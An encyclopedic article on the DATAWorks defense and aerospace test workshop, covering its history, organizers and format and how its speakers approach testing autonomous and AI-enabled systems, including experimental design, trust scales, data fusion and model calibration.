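# The DATAWorks defense testing workshop and its sessions on artificial intelligence

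## What DATAWorks is, how it began and who attends

The Defense and Aerospace Test and Analysis Workshop, or DATAWorks, is a yearly three-day meeting on testing military and aerospace systems and analyzing the results. It takes place in spring, nearly always in northern Virginia, and draws statisticians, engineers, psychologists and military evaluators. Its organizers are the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), NASA, and the American Statistical Association's Section on Statistics in Defense and National Security.

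DATAWorks originally focused on statistics. The organizers now invite work on data-driven evaluation in general, according to their page for the April 2026 meeting, *Defense and Aerospace Test and Analysis Workshop*. They list autonomy and AI-enabled systems among the technologies of interest, along with cybersecurity, space systems and hypersonics. An AI-enabled system is one in which an AI component, usually a trained model, does at least one important job. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction, and need not use machine learning. Speakers were already discussing tests of autonomy in 2019, and AI had its own sessions by 2023.

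### The four organizers

IDA is a nonprofit corporation that runs three federally funded research centers for the US government. It does much of its testing work for DOT&E. For instance, Wojton, Avery and Simpson wrote *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (2019) under a DOT&E task called "Test Science Applications". In *DATAWorks 2023* (2023), an IDA podcast from the workshop, the IDA statistician John Haman described the institute's Test Science Group as a mix of statisticians and research psychologists. The group includes psychologists because many tests depend on what a human operator notices. Haman complained that evaluators still tend to measure a soldier's awareness of the battlefield by asking the soldier, who cannot report what he or she missed.

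DOT&E refers to both an official and that official's office, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons. The office is interested in statistics because it must judge whether tests were adequate. A spokesman told Inside Defense (2016) that adequacy depends on the conditions of a test as well as the amount of testing, and that statistical planning lets evaluators know beforehand which questions they will be able to answer with the data. NASA became involved through an agreement with DOT&E to share good practice in "statistical engineering". The American Statistical Association brings in academics, and its workshop page, *DATAWorks*, gives the purpose as applying rigorous statistics to test design and data analysis.

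### Testing terms, and an example of a designed experiment

Test and evaluation, or T&E, means collecting data on a system under chosen conditions and using the data to judge how well it works. Developers and engineers do developmental testing while building the system, to find faults and check specifications. Operational testing checks whether the system helps ordinary military users do their mission in realistic conditions. A radar can reach its specified detection range on an instrumented site and still be of little use to a tired crew in a moving vehicle.

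At the Pentagon, DOT&E oversees operational testing. Developmental testing has its own director within the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). People who work on AI often use a longer label, TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use.

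DATAWorks speakers teach design of experiments more persistently than any other method. It means choosing test conditions by statistical rules so that a few trials reveal the effects of many factors. A factor is a condition that may change the outcome, such as light, and a level is a value the tester gives it, such as day or night. R. A. Fisher worked out most of the principles at an English agricultural station in the 1920s and 1930s, according to the National Academies' *A Short History of Experimental Design, with Commentary for Operational Testing*. The arithmetic in the following example comes from the same work.

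Suppose a team can run 24 trials of a camera system that spots vehicles. It wants to test three factors with two levels each: light (day or night), range (near or far) and ground (open or wooded). The traditional plan varies one factor at a time. To test light, the team runs four trials by day, near, on open ground, and four at night with range and ground unchanged. It then runs eight trials for range and eight for ground in the same way. If a single trial has variance σ², the estimated effect of darkness is the difference between two averages of four trials, so its variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2.

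In a factorial plan, the team instead runs each of the eight combinations of light, range and ground three times. This also takes 24 trials, but twelve are at night and twelve by day, with range and ground balanced across them. The variance of the estimated effect of darkness falls to σ²/12 + σ²/12 = σ²/6, a third of what it was, and the same holds for range and ground, because the team uses every trial to estimate all three effects.

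This calculation assumes that the effects add up. When they do not, the factorial plan has another advantage. A camera might work in darkness or at a distance but fail under both together, and the one-at-a-time plan would not reveal this failure because none of its trials is both dark and distant.

Full factorial plans soon become too large. Four factors with five levels each need 5⁴ = 625 trials, so statisticians have developed fractional designs, which run a chosen subset of the trials and give up information about the more complicated combinations of factors. A design also depends on assumptions about the system. The National Academies give the example of a tester who believes that the chance of a hit falls linearly with distance. The efficient plan is then to fire half the shots from the nearest point and half from the farthest, but that plan cannot reveal a curve if the true relationship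 is one.

The number of trials a test needs depends on the statistical power required, which is the probability that the test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A DOT&E briefing, *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), presents power analysis as the way to settle "how much testing is enough". The answer holds only for the factors and effect sizes that testers specify, which is a modest limitation for a torpedo but a more serious one for a system whose weak points nobody can list in advance.

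### From Army conferences to DATAWorks

American weapons testers and statisticians had been meeting for decades before anyone used the name DATAWorks. In the 1950s, a survey found that scientists at more than 30 Army facilities felt they needed help with experimental design, and the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks proposed a conference. The first took place in October 1955. *62 Years of the Conference on the Design of Experiments* reports that the original conference ran until 1994, that an Army Conference on Applied Statistics succeeded it in 1995, and that the meeting was called the Conference on Applied Statistics in Defense from 2014 to 2016. The series regularly included clinical sessions, where a presenter brought an unsolved problem to a panel of experts.

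The last meeting in that series, the Conference on Applied Statistics in Defense in October 2016, was already much like DATAWorks. Its abstracts describe tutorials by IDA staff on Bayesian analysis and on surveys, and an Army Research Laboratory assessment of path-planning software for ground robots.

Meanwhile the testers had started their own meeting, the Science of Test Workshop, held in 2016 and 2017. The first was probably the "Rigorous Test and Evaluation Workshop" that Inside Defense reported on from Arlington in April 2016. The Pentagon and NASA planned it, and J. Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, gave the opening keynote, which used the F-35 fighter as one of its examples. The International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA, 2016) names IDA as a third organizer.

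In March 2018 the organizers combined the Science of Test Workshop with the Conference on Applied Statistics in Defense (Wojton, Pinelis and Freeman, 2018, *DATAWorks 2018 Focuses on Rigorous Statistical Approaches*). The new workshop met in Springfield, Virginia. IDA's president, David Chu, asked the audience for help "in educating decision makers about statistical issues", which suggests he thought decision makers' understanding of statistics was a bigger problem than the methods themselves.

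The merger explains the workshop's odd numbering. *Editorial for the ITEA Journal Special Issue on DATAWorks, September 2024* (Haman and Das, 2024) calls the 2024 meeting the ninth annual workshop, although it was only the seventh year under that name. Counting back puts the first workshop in 2016, so the organizers include the two Science of Test workshops but not the much older Army series. They must also count 2020, when there was no in-person meeting. The organizers seem to have adopted this numbering later, since *DATAWorks 2018 Focuses on Rigorous Statistical Approaches in Defense and Aerospace* (2018), in the statisticians' membership magazine Amstat News, called the Springfield meeting "inaugural".

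### Format and attendance

In 2018, attendees spent the first day in a full-day tutorial of their choice, on a subject such as survey construction or the programming language R, and the other two days in shorter tutorials and talks. The organizers kept roughly this pattern for several years. The 2019 meeting, again in Springfield, sold out, according to Medlin's *Highlights from DATAWorks 2019* (2019).

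The pandemic closed the 2020 venue about two weeks before the workshop was due to start. IDA staff turned part of the program into free webinars, which ran until the end of May. They had to drop the keynotes and posters, but more than 100 people attended each session, according to IDA's *DATAWorks 2020 Webinar Series* (2020). In the last webinar, a tutorial, IDA's cyber specialists showed how to use phishing and cracking to take control of a toy dart turret. For 2021, the organizers booked a hotel in Maryland and prepared an online version as a backup, as announced in Amstat News' *DATAWorks 2021 to Focus on Statistical Approaches in Defense, Aerospace* (2020).

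Since 2022 the workshop has met at IDA's headquarters in Alexandria, with a virtual audience in at least the first three of those years. The 2022 program included speed sessions. On IDA's podcast *DATAWorks 2022* (2022), Kelly Horst, an IDA researcher and Army veteran, described sitting through all 19 talks in three hours. Each speaker had eight or nine minutes, and the talks served partly to advertise the posters. Three of the speakers were West Point cadets.

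By 2026 the agenda no longer included full-day courses. The first two days opened with keynotes and the third with a panel. Parallel breakout sessions followed, most of them 90 minutes long, with mini-tutorials alongside. The first evening included a poster session and a reception. Students could apply for grants.

The fullest attendance figures are for 2024. Haman and Das report over 90 speakers, roughly 225 in-person attendees and around 75 online. If the 300 or so attendees include the speakers, nearly one in three presented. They say the attendees came from government, universities, industry, national laboratories and the armed services.

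DOT&E's *Mapping Between DATAWorks talks and DOTE Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024) matches 63 talks and tutorials with the office's strategy. IDA staff gave 13 of them, NASA staff (including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory) took part in 11, and DOT&E staff took part in two. Three of the four organizers therefore supplied about two fifths of this part of the program.

The other speakers came from organizations such as Virginia Tech, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the Air Force Institute of Technology, and the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories. A few contractors, including Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, also took part. The table lists none of the large commercial AI developers, even though several sessions that year were about AI.

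Attendance depends on federal travel money. *Diversifying T&E Workforce and Digitising T&E Planning* (2025), an editorial in the ITEA Journal, reported growing doubt that government employees would get any funding for workshops. The April 2025 meeting went ahead, before the cuts to DOT&E later that year.

### What the organizers publish, and who checks it

Most of the material available to outsiders is slides on the workshop's website, along with recordings of some talks. Nobody reviews these as a journal would. For the 2026 workshop, abstracts were due on February 10 and the organizers promised an answer by February 17, which is enough time to decide whether a talk fits the program but hardly enough to check an analysis. Slides also omit what the speaker explained aloud, so a striking number in an old deck may be missing its caveat.

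IDA publishes many of its own staff's briefings, posters and papers as numbered documents, and its Test Science Research Document Library collects them alongside training courses. These documents usually carry the words "approved for public release", which means the government allows anyone to read them but doesn't indicate whether the statistics are right. The cover of the 2019 report by Wojton and colleagues has both the release notice and the word "draft". IDA's standard notice also says that the views are not the official position of the Defense Department.

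Peer-reviewed work from DATAWorks appears in the ITEA Journal, the association's quarterly, which began an annual special issue on the workshop in September 2023. ITEA (2023) lists ten peer-reviewed articles in that first issue. One continues work from the 2020 webinars, where Elliot Bartis of IDA described the plan for validating a Navy simulation that predicts how well torpedoes perform. In the article, Carrington Metts and Curtis Miller present a statistical test for whether the simulation's output differs from data on real torpedoes in the water. They had to adapt the test because the simulation covered two variants of the torpedo and the water trials covered only one.

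The 2024 issue had nine technical articles, eight of them based on research that speakers had presented at the workshop. Eight is few compared with the 63 talks and tutorials, even if a few others are published elsewhere. The 2025 issue received a record number of submissions. Haman and Das say that several researchers reviewed each article in the 2024 issue. The reviewers belong to the same testing community as the authors, and the guest editors have included IDA and NASA staff. This is common in a small field, and such reviewers are well placed to catch a misused method, but they are less likely to question assumptions that the whole community shares.

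Some of the workshop is closed. The agenda for April 23, 2026 includes a tutorial and an afternoon session for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government may share only for an official purpose. The public agenda lists only a time and the label "CUI" for the closed session, without titles or speakers. Open sessions can still cover named weapons. For example, V. Bram Lillard and Rebecca Medlin of IDA presented a case study of F-35 reliability in 2019.

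## 2018 to 2022: how to test a system that makes its own decisions

The keynotes that Wojton and colleagues highlighted after the first DATAWorks, in March 2018, were about statistics, collaboration and hypersonic flight. AI was not yet a main topic. But IDA was already studying autonomy for other parts of the Pentagon. In June, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) told the Pentagon's developmental testers in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that traditional statistical methods could not guarantee adequate coverage of what autonomous systems might do.

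The subject reached the workshop in 2019, when at least three of the talks in Medlin's highlights touched on it. Charles Clancy of Virginia Tech gave a keynote on how advances in AI affect testing and how testers could use AI. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist to DOT&E's director, called for sequential testing from the earliest concept onward, so that each round can shape the next. Daniel Porter of IDA presented "Demystifying the Black Box: A Test Strategy for Autonomy". Testers can observe a black box's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings.

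Porter argues that no test covers every situation a system will meet, so testers must infer how it will behave in situations they never tried. To do that, they need a model of how the system makes decisions. The model may be wrong, so they have to test it as well.

### What 59 successes can show

Suppose a team tests a target-recognition system 59 times and it succeeds every time. If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%, without knowing how the system works. The trials must be independent and run under conditions randomly sampled from those the system will face, because the claim applies only to that mix of conditions.

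If ten factors matter, each with two levels, they make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 59 trials can cover at most 59 of them. A fault that appears only when five of the factors take particular values would affect one combination in 32. The success rate would then be about 97%, so the team's claim would be true, but 59 random trials would miss the fault about 15% of the time. If the fault affected only one combination, they would miss it 94% of the time.

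A rare fault might not matter much if the conditions that trigger it arose at random, but an enemy who discovers the fault can create those conditions on purpose. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. A 3% failure rate averaged over many missions is less tolerable if the failures all come on the same day.

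Conventional systems can also have more combinations of conditions than testers can try, but testers usually manage. For example, a radar's detection range might depend on ten factors with two levels each, which makes 1,024 combinations. If only single factors and pairs of factors affect the range, 56 numbers describe it: one average, ten single effects and 45 pair effects. A well-chosen set of 59 trials can estimate all 56, although it leaves little data for measuring noise. The team can then calculate the range for the 965 or more combinations it never tried.

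The reasoning here depends mostly on the assumption that effects are simple, which physics often justifies. For example, a radar echo weakens gradually with distance, so a radar that reliably detects an aircraft at 10 and 20 kilometers will almost certainly detect it at 15.

A learned system may not behave so smoothly. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a system might detect a pedestrian in one image but miss a pedestrian in another that looks almost the same to a human. In that case, testers have no reason to expect the result at an intermediate condition to lie between the results on either side.

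David Tate of IDA raised a further difficulty in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a conference briefing from October 2019, six months after that year's DATAWorks. Testers cannot rely on design of experiments alone, according to Tate (2019), because they do not know all the factors. This undermines even the count of 1,024 combinations, which assumes that somebody has listed the right ten factors.

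Tate wanted to keep the older methods. One of the briefing's examples, a planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, combines them with a search for regions where performance changes steeply. It finds these regions by fitting a statistical model to simulations of the autonomy software, then concentrates tests there while still covering the rest of the test space. This should help testers find sudden failures that the simulation reproduces, but not failures whose cause the simulation leaves out.

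Many automated systems do not have this problem. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which compare the reading of an easily understood sensor with a threshold. The brakes have few enough possible states for ordinary testing to work.

### Modeling how the system decides

Human decision-making is also opaque, yet armies send soldiers onto terrain where nobody has tested them. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is reasonable. Anyone who has reached 18 can probably walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because people have a general method of walking. Testers cannot assume that a machine has one, so they need evidence. According to IDA's *Test Science Research Document Library*, the team gave this briefing to DOT&E's director, deputies and chief scientist, so it was a separate companion to Porter's workshop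 talk.

A longer companion, *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020), followed in February 2020. It uses the example of a vehicle that must stay on a road. The vehicle senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and it reacts to a sharp rise in the ground. Testers might plot its chance of avoiding the road's edge against the edge's visual contrast, even though the vehicle doesn't react to contrast.

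If the high-contrast edges on a test track also have curbs, contrast will predict the results well there but fail at a brightly painted edge without a curb. Testers must therefore vary the factor that causes the decision, not just one that accompanies it.

Wojton and Porter divide a system's decisions into what goal to pursue, what the current situation is and what to do next. They want programs to build in measurements of these decisions, which they call "cognitive instrumentation", and to keep collecting the data throughout a system's life. The data would help explain accidents such as two cited by Sparrow and colleagues, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck at 60 miles an hour. An observer outside the car cannot tell whether it failed to detect the truck, misjudged what the truck was doing or chose the wrong response, and each fault needs a different repair.

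Checking the model of the system's decisions is circular, because testers need data to obtain the model but need the model to collect valid data. Porter gave a talk on this problem in the 2020 DATAWorks webinars, IDA reported. Safety makes the problem harder, because testers want simulated trials before they release a dangerous machine onto a range, and the simulation has to include whatever the machine reacts to.

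In the Air Force briefing, a system judges whether something is a threat partly by the angle of its gun barrel. A simulator could reproduce the sensor's physics perfectly and still give misleading results if the simulated barrel never moved.

Wojton and Porter propose testing in repeated cycles, accepting more risk as evidence accumulates. Testers build a first model from the system's design, its training data and its responses to controlled inputs. They check the simulation against that model, run simulated trials, and then run limited live trials that could prove the model wrong. They compare the live and simulated success rates at each condition.

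In the briefing's example, simulated and live success rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points, which is generous for a dependable system. Within that limit, a simulation could predict a 5% failure rate when the live rate is 15%, three times as high.

IDA published a fuller account that May in a paper, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020). The paper is the first part of a two-part roadmap and covers the effectiveness of AI and autonomous systems. IDA's summary of the webinars refers readers to it.

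### The difficult case: one large neural network

The strategy suits systems with separate parts. Wojton and Porter describe a vision system in which one module detects edges, another builds shapes, and others assemble, locate and identify objects. Testers can check each module and calculate how uncertainty passes from one to the next. A single large neural network has no such modules, and Wojton and Porter expect it to need far more data, perhaps at great expense.

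The usual checks on critical software do not help much either. Life-critical aviation software must pass a coverage test based on the structure of its code. Kuhn says in *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshop* that engineers cannot use this test on neural networks. A trained network contains no procedural logic to trace. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) compare the way a network produces an answer with having a hunch.

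Tate's briefing includes a good example for testing Porter's argument. PilotNet, a network from the chipmaker Nvidia, produces steering commands directly from camera images and keeps no internal representation of the terrain. Researchers analyzed which pixels influenced the steering most and found that the road surface had almost no effect. The steering depended on features that indicate where the road is not.

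A tester can use this finding to build a rough model of the car's decisions, in which the car steers by the boundaries of the road. Without understanding the whole network, the tester can then choose trials where the car might fail, such as driving on a road where snow hides the boundaries.

But the pixel analysis covers only the images that the researchers gave the network, so it cannot rule out a failure after an imperceptible change of the kind Koopman and colleagues describe. Wojton and Porter acknowledge that such techniques are also limited because they assume valid inputs, while a fully autonomous machine can change what information it receives by choosing where to go.

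More detailed measurements would not be enough by themselves. Haugh and colleagues note that it takes many tricky steps to get from a list of the weights in one layer to a statement such as "the system seems to be recognizing cats by their ears and coloration". Some researchers want systems to report their own reasons, but testers would then have to check those reports against what happens inside the system.

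Wojton and Porter overstate their case when they say that inference about black boxes is impossible. The 59 trials support a sound inference about a black box, as long as future conditions resemble the sample. The argument is much stronger for new conditions, which military testers have most reason to worry about.

A decision model still requires assumptions. Testers check it in a limited number of situations and then assume that the system will decide the same way in others. But they have stated this assumption, so they can design trials to try to disprove it. The problem is still unsolved. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the unknown performance of black-box components in untested scenarios as a challenge.

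A system that kept learning in service would be even harder to test, because each change could invalidate earlier tests. Wojton and Porter thought individual machines were a long way from learning like this. They compared the flying hours of the F-35A fighter with the training of OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at a video game. The entire planned F-35A fleet would have to fly for 200 years to gather as much experience.

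One proposal for systems too dangerous to test fully in advance was gradual release. Testers would approve one limited capability for use under human supervision, collect data in the field and then allow riskier tasks. This approach depends on supervisors knowing when to overrule the system.

### Measuring operators' trust

Operators may miss a poor system's errors if they trust it too much, or may not use a good system if they trust it too little. At DATAWorks 2019, Heather Wojton of IDA gave a talk on how to build valid and reliable scales for measuring psychological attributes. Her team was developing its own scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST).

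TOAST has nine statements, which operators rate from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations." The other five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently." Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated the scale in two studies, using separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both studies, the answers fell into the same two groups, understanding and performance. Scores on each group also predicted scores on related psychological measures. These results are reasonable evidence that the questionnaire measures an attitude consistently, but they do not show what operators will do. IDA's library lists the validation work as a 2019 document and does not list a DATAWorks presentation of it.

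*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, an April 2022 presentation by the developers (Porter and Fealing, 2022), went further and recommended TOAST for any human using any system, including to predict when operators would misuse or neglect automation. DATAWorks met that same month, and Steven Rabinowitz of IDA mentioned on IDA's podcast that he had enjoyed sessions there on AI. IDA's entry for the TOAST presentation gives no venue, however, so it is unclear whether it was part of the workshop.

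Caitlan Fealing then tested whether the scale predicts real choices outside a military setting. Porter and Fealing (2022), also titled *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, describes the online experiment, which used people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 419 who began, 120 left early and Fealing removed five, leaving 294. The report is dated July, and its appendix contains a briefing dated June 29, two months after DATAWorks.

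Participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings, either manually or by using an automated "Helper". Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest. Some read an explanation of how Helper worked, while others read an unrelated text of similar length. In the first phase, they decided whether to use Helper for each picture. In the second, they had to choose Helper or manual sorting for four pictures at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points per error. They filled in TOAST before training and after each phase.

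After the first phase, trust fell among people with the 60% Helper and did not change significantly among those with the 90% Helper. After the second phase, trust fell in both groups. The scale therefore distinguished a good assistant from a bad one, at least while people could decide each case separately.

As the penalties increased, the share of people who chose to sort manually rose from 56% to between 66% and 69%. But final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with how strongly individuals responded to the penalties (r = −0.03). With 294 participants, the study would probably have detected even a fairly weak relationship.

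That measure of behavior reflects only how much a person's choices changed with the penalty, so someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both score zero. A correlation between trust and total use could therefore go undetected. Porter and Fealing suggest another explanation, that the random order of the penalties obscured the relationship.

The participants also had little at stake, since the bonus for good performance in each phase was 50 cents. 63% of those who quit were in the groups that received the explanation of Helper, so the people who remained in those groups may have been unusually patient.

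Porter and Fealing still concluded that wider use of TOAST would help researchers predict how people will accept new systems, though their experiment gives little support for this. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues had already noted in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), a study of an older and more popular questionnaire, that trust may not perfectly predict reliance. People may use a machine they distrust because they are busy or bored, or ignore one they trust because the stakes are high.

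A TOAST score also doesn't measure whether the trust is justified. An operator can sincerely agree with "I understand the system's limitations" and be wrong, which is the same weakness of self-reports that John Haman complained about. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate argues that it is not useful to treat trust as a single thing, and Yosef Razin returned to the confusion around the word at the 2024 workshop. To find out whether operators rely on a machine appropriately, testers need to record which of its answers the operators accept and compare those with the answers that are correct.

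## 2023 and 2024: AI gets sessions of its own

The 2024 workshop had two sessions with AI in their names, "Applications, Tools, and Methods for AI" and "AI & Large Language Models". In its table of that year's 63 talks and tutorials, DOT&E tagged most of them with a skill area and the part of its strategy they served, which gives a rough measure of how far AI had spread. Twelve had the AI tag, and seven of those were in the two AI sessions.

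The tag is a little inconsistent. It covers a talk on estimating microbial contamination for planetary protection but leaves out one on extracting data from long documents with a language model. It also leaves out a Los Alamos talk on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Counting by title as well adds six talks to the twelve, for a total of 18.

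Eight of the 18 seem to be about testing AI or judging its output. Another eight are about building AI or using it for other work, such as predicting temperatures aboard a spacecraft. The other two list speakers from national laboratories but no talk titles. In the session on large language models, only two of the six titles mention them. Most of the talks tagged AI were fairly accessible. DOT&E rated the difficulty of ten and marked only one as suitable for technical experts.

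Some speakers used AI to help with testing itself. ITEA's 2023 special issue includes an example from aerial refueling by Nelson Walker and colleagues. Engineers classify the fuel-pressure data after a flight, but they often disagree. Walker's team wrote a program that detects where the data change and applies rules to classify each stretch. A bad rule would cause the program to repeat the same mistake, but its consistency makes results easier to compare.

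### Systems "built to change over time"

All twelve talks tagged AI came under the fourth pillar of DOT&E's strategy, which concerns weapons "built to change over time". In slides for a keynote on emerging technologies, DOT&E (2024) called for "fluid & iterative" testing of these systems throughout their lives. The pillar also covers ordinary software that changes quickly, the subject of another 2024 talk.

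Retraining a system can invalidate its earlier test results, just as learning during use would. Testers can repeat the old trials to look for new failures, but developers who know those trials may tune the system to pass them, so each round of testing needs some new trials. Even an unchanged model may become less accurate if its surroundings change.

DOT&E was also preparing for this work outside DATAWorks. In October 2023 Kristen Alexander, its chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, gave a briefing called *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) summarizes university research that the office funded. Under the fourth pillar, the researchers set up a shared environment for assessing AI and built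 a tool that helps testers choose test sets to cover a specified domain. At DATAWorks 2024, Douglas Schmidt of DOT&E gave a keynote on AI.

### Agreeing on what a model must do

Robert Edman and Kate Maffey, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the US Army, presented machine learning test and evaluation (MLTE). In this approach, the people building a system first negotiate the qualities that the model and the system need, then evaluate those qualities and document the results.

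Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) explains why negotiation is necessary. The data scientists who develop a model often have no requirements, no information about the larger system and no representative test data. The software engineers who must fit the model into that system often receive neither documentation nor test data, and they do not know how to test a model.

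Suppose data scientists train a vehicle detector for a small drone and report that it finds 95% of the vehicles in their test images. The engineers need it to process ten images a second on the drone's computer, work at dusk and produce few enough false alarms for one operator to check. The 95% figure doesn't show whether the detector meets any of these needs. After negotiating, the two groups might require it to find 90% of vehicles at dusk, in images from the drone's own camera, with at most two false alarms a minute. They would also have to decide who collects the images.

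A record of the agreed requirements and results lets a later tester see what the developers checked. It cannot include a quality nobody thought of, and Tate raised the same difficulty about factors in a designed experiment. But a missing quality is easier to notice in a written list than in a single accuracy figure.

The test images need checking too. Haga, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say in *Data Verification Validation and Accreditation for AI Enabled Capabilities* that data should be consistent, correct and representative of the intended use. Accreditation is the formal decision that the data are good enough for that use. A thousand correctly labeled photographs of a desert at noon would be consistent and correct, but testers could not use them to learn how the drone performs at dusk. Haga and colleagues warn that the checks are often ad hoc.

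### A notional test of data fusion

Adam Miller and Logan Ausman of IDA considered systems that use AI to combine data from several sources and help people analyze it. They demonstrated their approach on a notional test of such a system, so they had no trial results. IDA's summary lists technical performance, meaning the accuracy of the AI's output, as one of the measures.

Accuracy is harder to define for data fusion than for labeling a picture. Suppose three sensors send 25 reports about ten vehicles, and the AI must group the reports by vehicle. It could merge two vehicles into one or split one vehicle into two. If it makes one mistake of each kind, it still counts ten vehicles, and testers who check only the total will miss both mistakes. To find them, testers need to know which vehicle caused each report, which they can work out on a test range by fitting every vehicle with a GPS recorder.

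To find out whether the output helps its users, testers could ask several headquarters staffs to work through some scenarios with the AI and other scenarios with the separate sensor feeds, then compare the speed and quality of their decisions. Staffs improve with practice, so half should start with the AI and half without it, and no staff should see the same scenario twice.

Eight staffs with four scenarios each produce 32 results, but results from the same staff tend to resemble each other. An analyst who treats them as 32 independent trials will be too confident in the conclusion. An AI with a high accuracy score could also make a staff's decisions worse if people stop checking for its rare mistakes.

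### Trust and trustworthiness

Yosef Razin's 2024 talk was about how much people should rely on such a system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a journal paper with the same title as the talk, distinguishes trustworthiness from trust, which testers often confuse. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how much someone should trust it for a particular goal in particular conditions, while trust is a person's state of mind. A person's trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness.

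Vendors generally benefit when customers trust a product more, whether or not the product deserves it. Testers should instead measure both trust and trustworthiness and look for a mismatch. To assess trustworthiness, they need recordings of the system's performance and evidence that its intended users can operate it correctly. Razin and Alexander recommend measuring trust by combining questionnaires with observations of behavior or physical reactions. Researchers have proposed more than 60 trust questionnaires, of varying quality. The paper's suggestions include TOAST.

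Razin and Alexander's main example is the Patriot air defense system. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system rather than question unusual reports.

By the same calculation as for the 59 trials, nine successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 72%. More importantly, intercepting missiles does not show how often the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. Before the war, testers had used a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from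 the tests.

The two accidents had many causes, and Razin and Alexander say that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths. The case therefore shows how excessive trust can contribute to an accident, but not how much it contributed to these two. They also attribute more than 700 crashes involving driving automation to probable excessive trust, but this example is less convincing because crash totals do not show what the drivers believed.

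Making a system explain itself does not necessarily solve the problem. According to research that Razin and Alexander cite, users tend to make a quick overall judgment rather than examine each explanation critically, as some designers assume they will, and the mere presence of an explanation, even an inaccurate one, can raise their trust. Explanations can also add to an operator's workload, and an overloaded operator may rely on the machine for lack of time to do anything else.

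Trust also changes with experience, in ways that are hard to predict. Razin and Alexander say users may never begin to trust a system whose performance falls below a threshold of 70% to 85%, depending on the task. They describe trust as brittle after a failure, but cite simulated emergencies in which people followed robots they had already seen make dangerous mistakes. One questionnaire at the end of a test would miss these changes. Razin and Alexander recommend measuring trust repeatedly, training operators in simulators and starting them on small or low-risk tasks.

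Tate had argued earlier that no important kind of trust can be "built in" through design and testing alone. Razin and Alexander agree that more is needed but are more optimistic about measuring trust. They also point out that different people need different evidence. An operator needs to know when a system is likely to fail, while a regulator may need to know how it reaches its answers.

### Checking whether a model's confidence is justified

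Operators could adjust their trust case by case if a model's confidence figures were reliable. An image classifier typically assigns a probability to each possible label and outputs the most probable one. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

In an article in ITEA's 2023 special issue, Alexei Skurikhin and colleagues at Los Alamos examined the calibration of ten deep learning models that classify aerial and satellite scenes. They treated the trained models as black boxes and compared their accuracy, expected calibration error and Brier scores, including on altered copies of images. Testers can calculate the same measures without access to a model's inner workings if they have its probabilities and the correct labels.

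To calculate expected calibration error, an analyst sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group, the analyst finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of images in group b and N is the total number. If a model labels 100 images with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If these are all the images in the test, the expected calibration error is also 0.20.

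The Brier score measures the squared error of the probabilities. For each image, the analyst compares the probability of each label with 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, squares the differences and adds them up. The score is the average of these sums over all images, and lower is better.

A simpler version depends only on whether the chosen label was correct. In the example, each correct answer contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer contributes (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the model had given a confidence of 70% instead, the score would have been 0.21 for the same labels.

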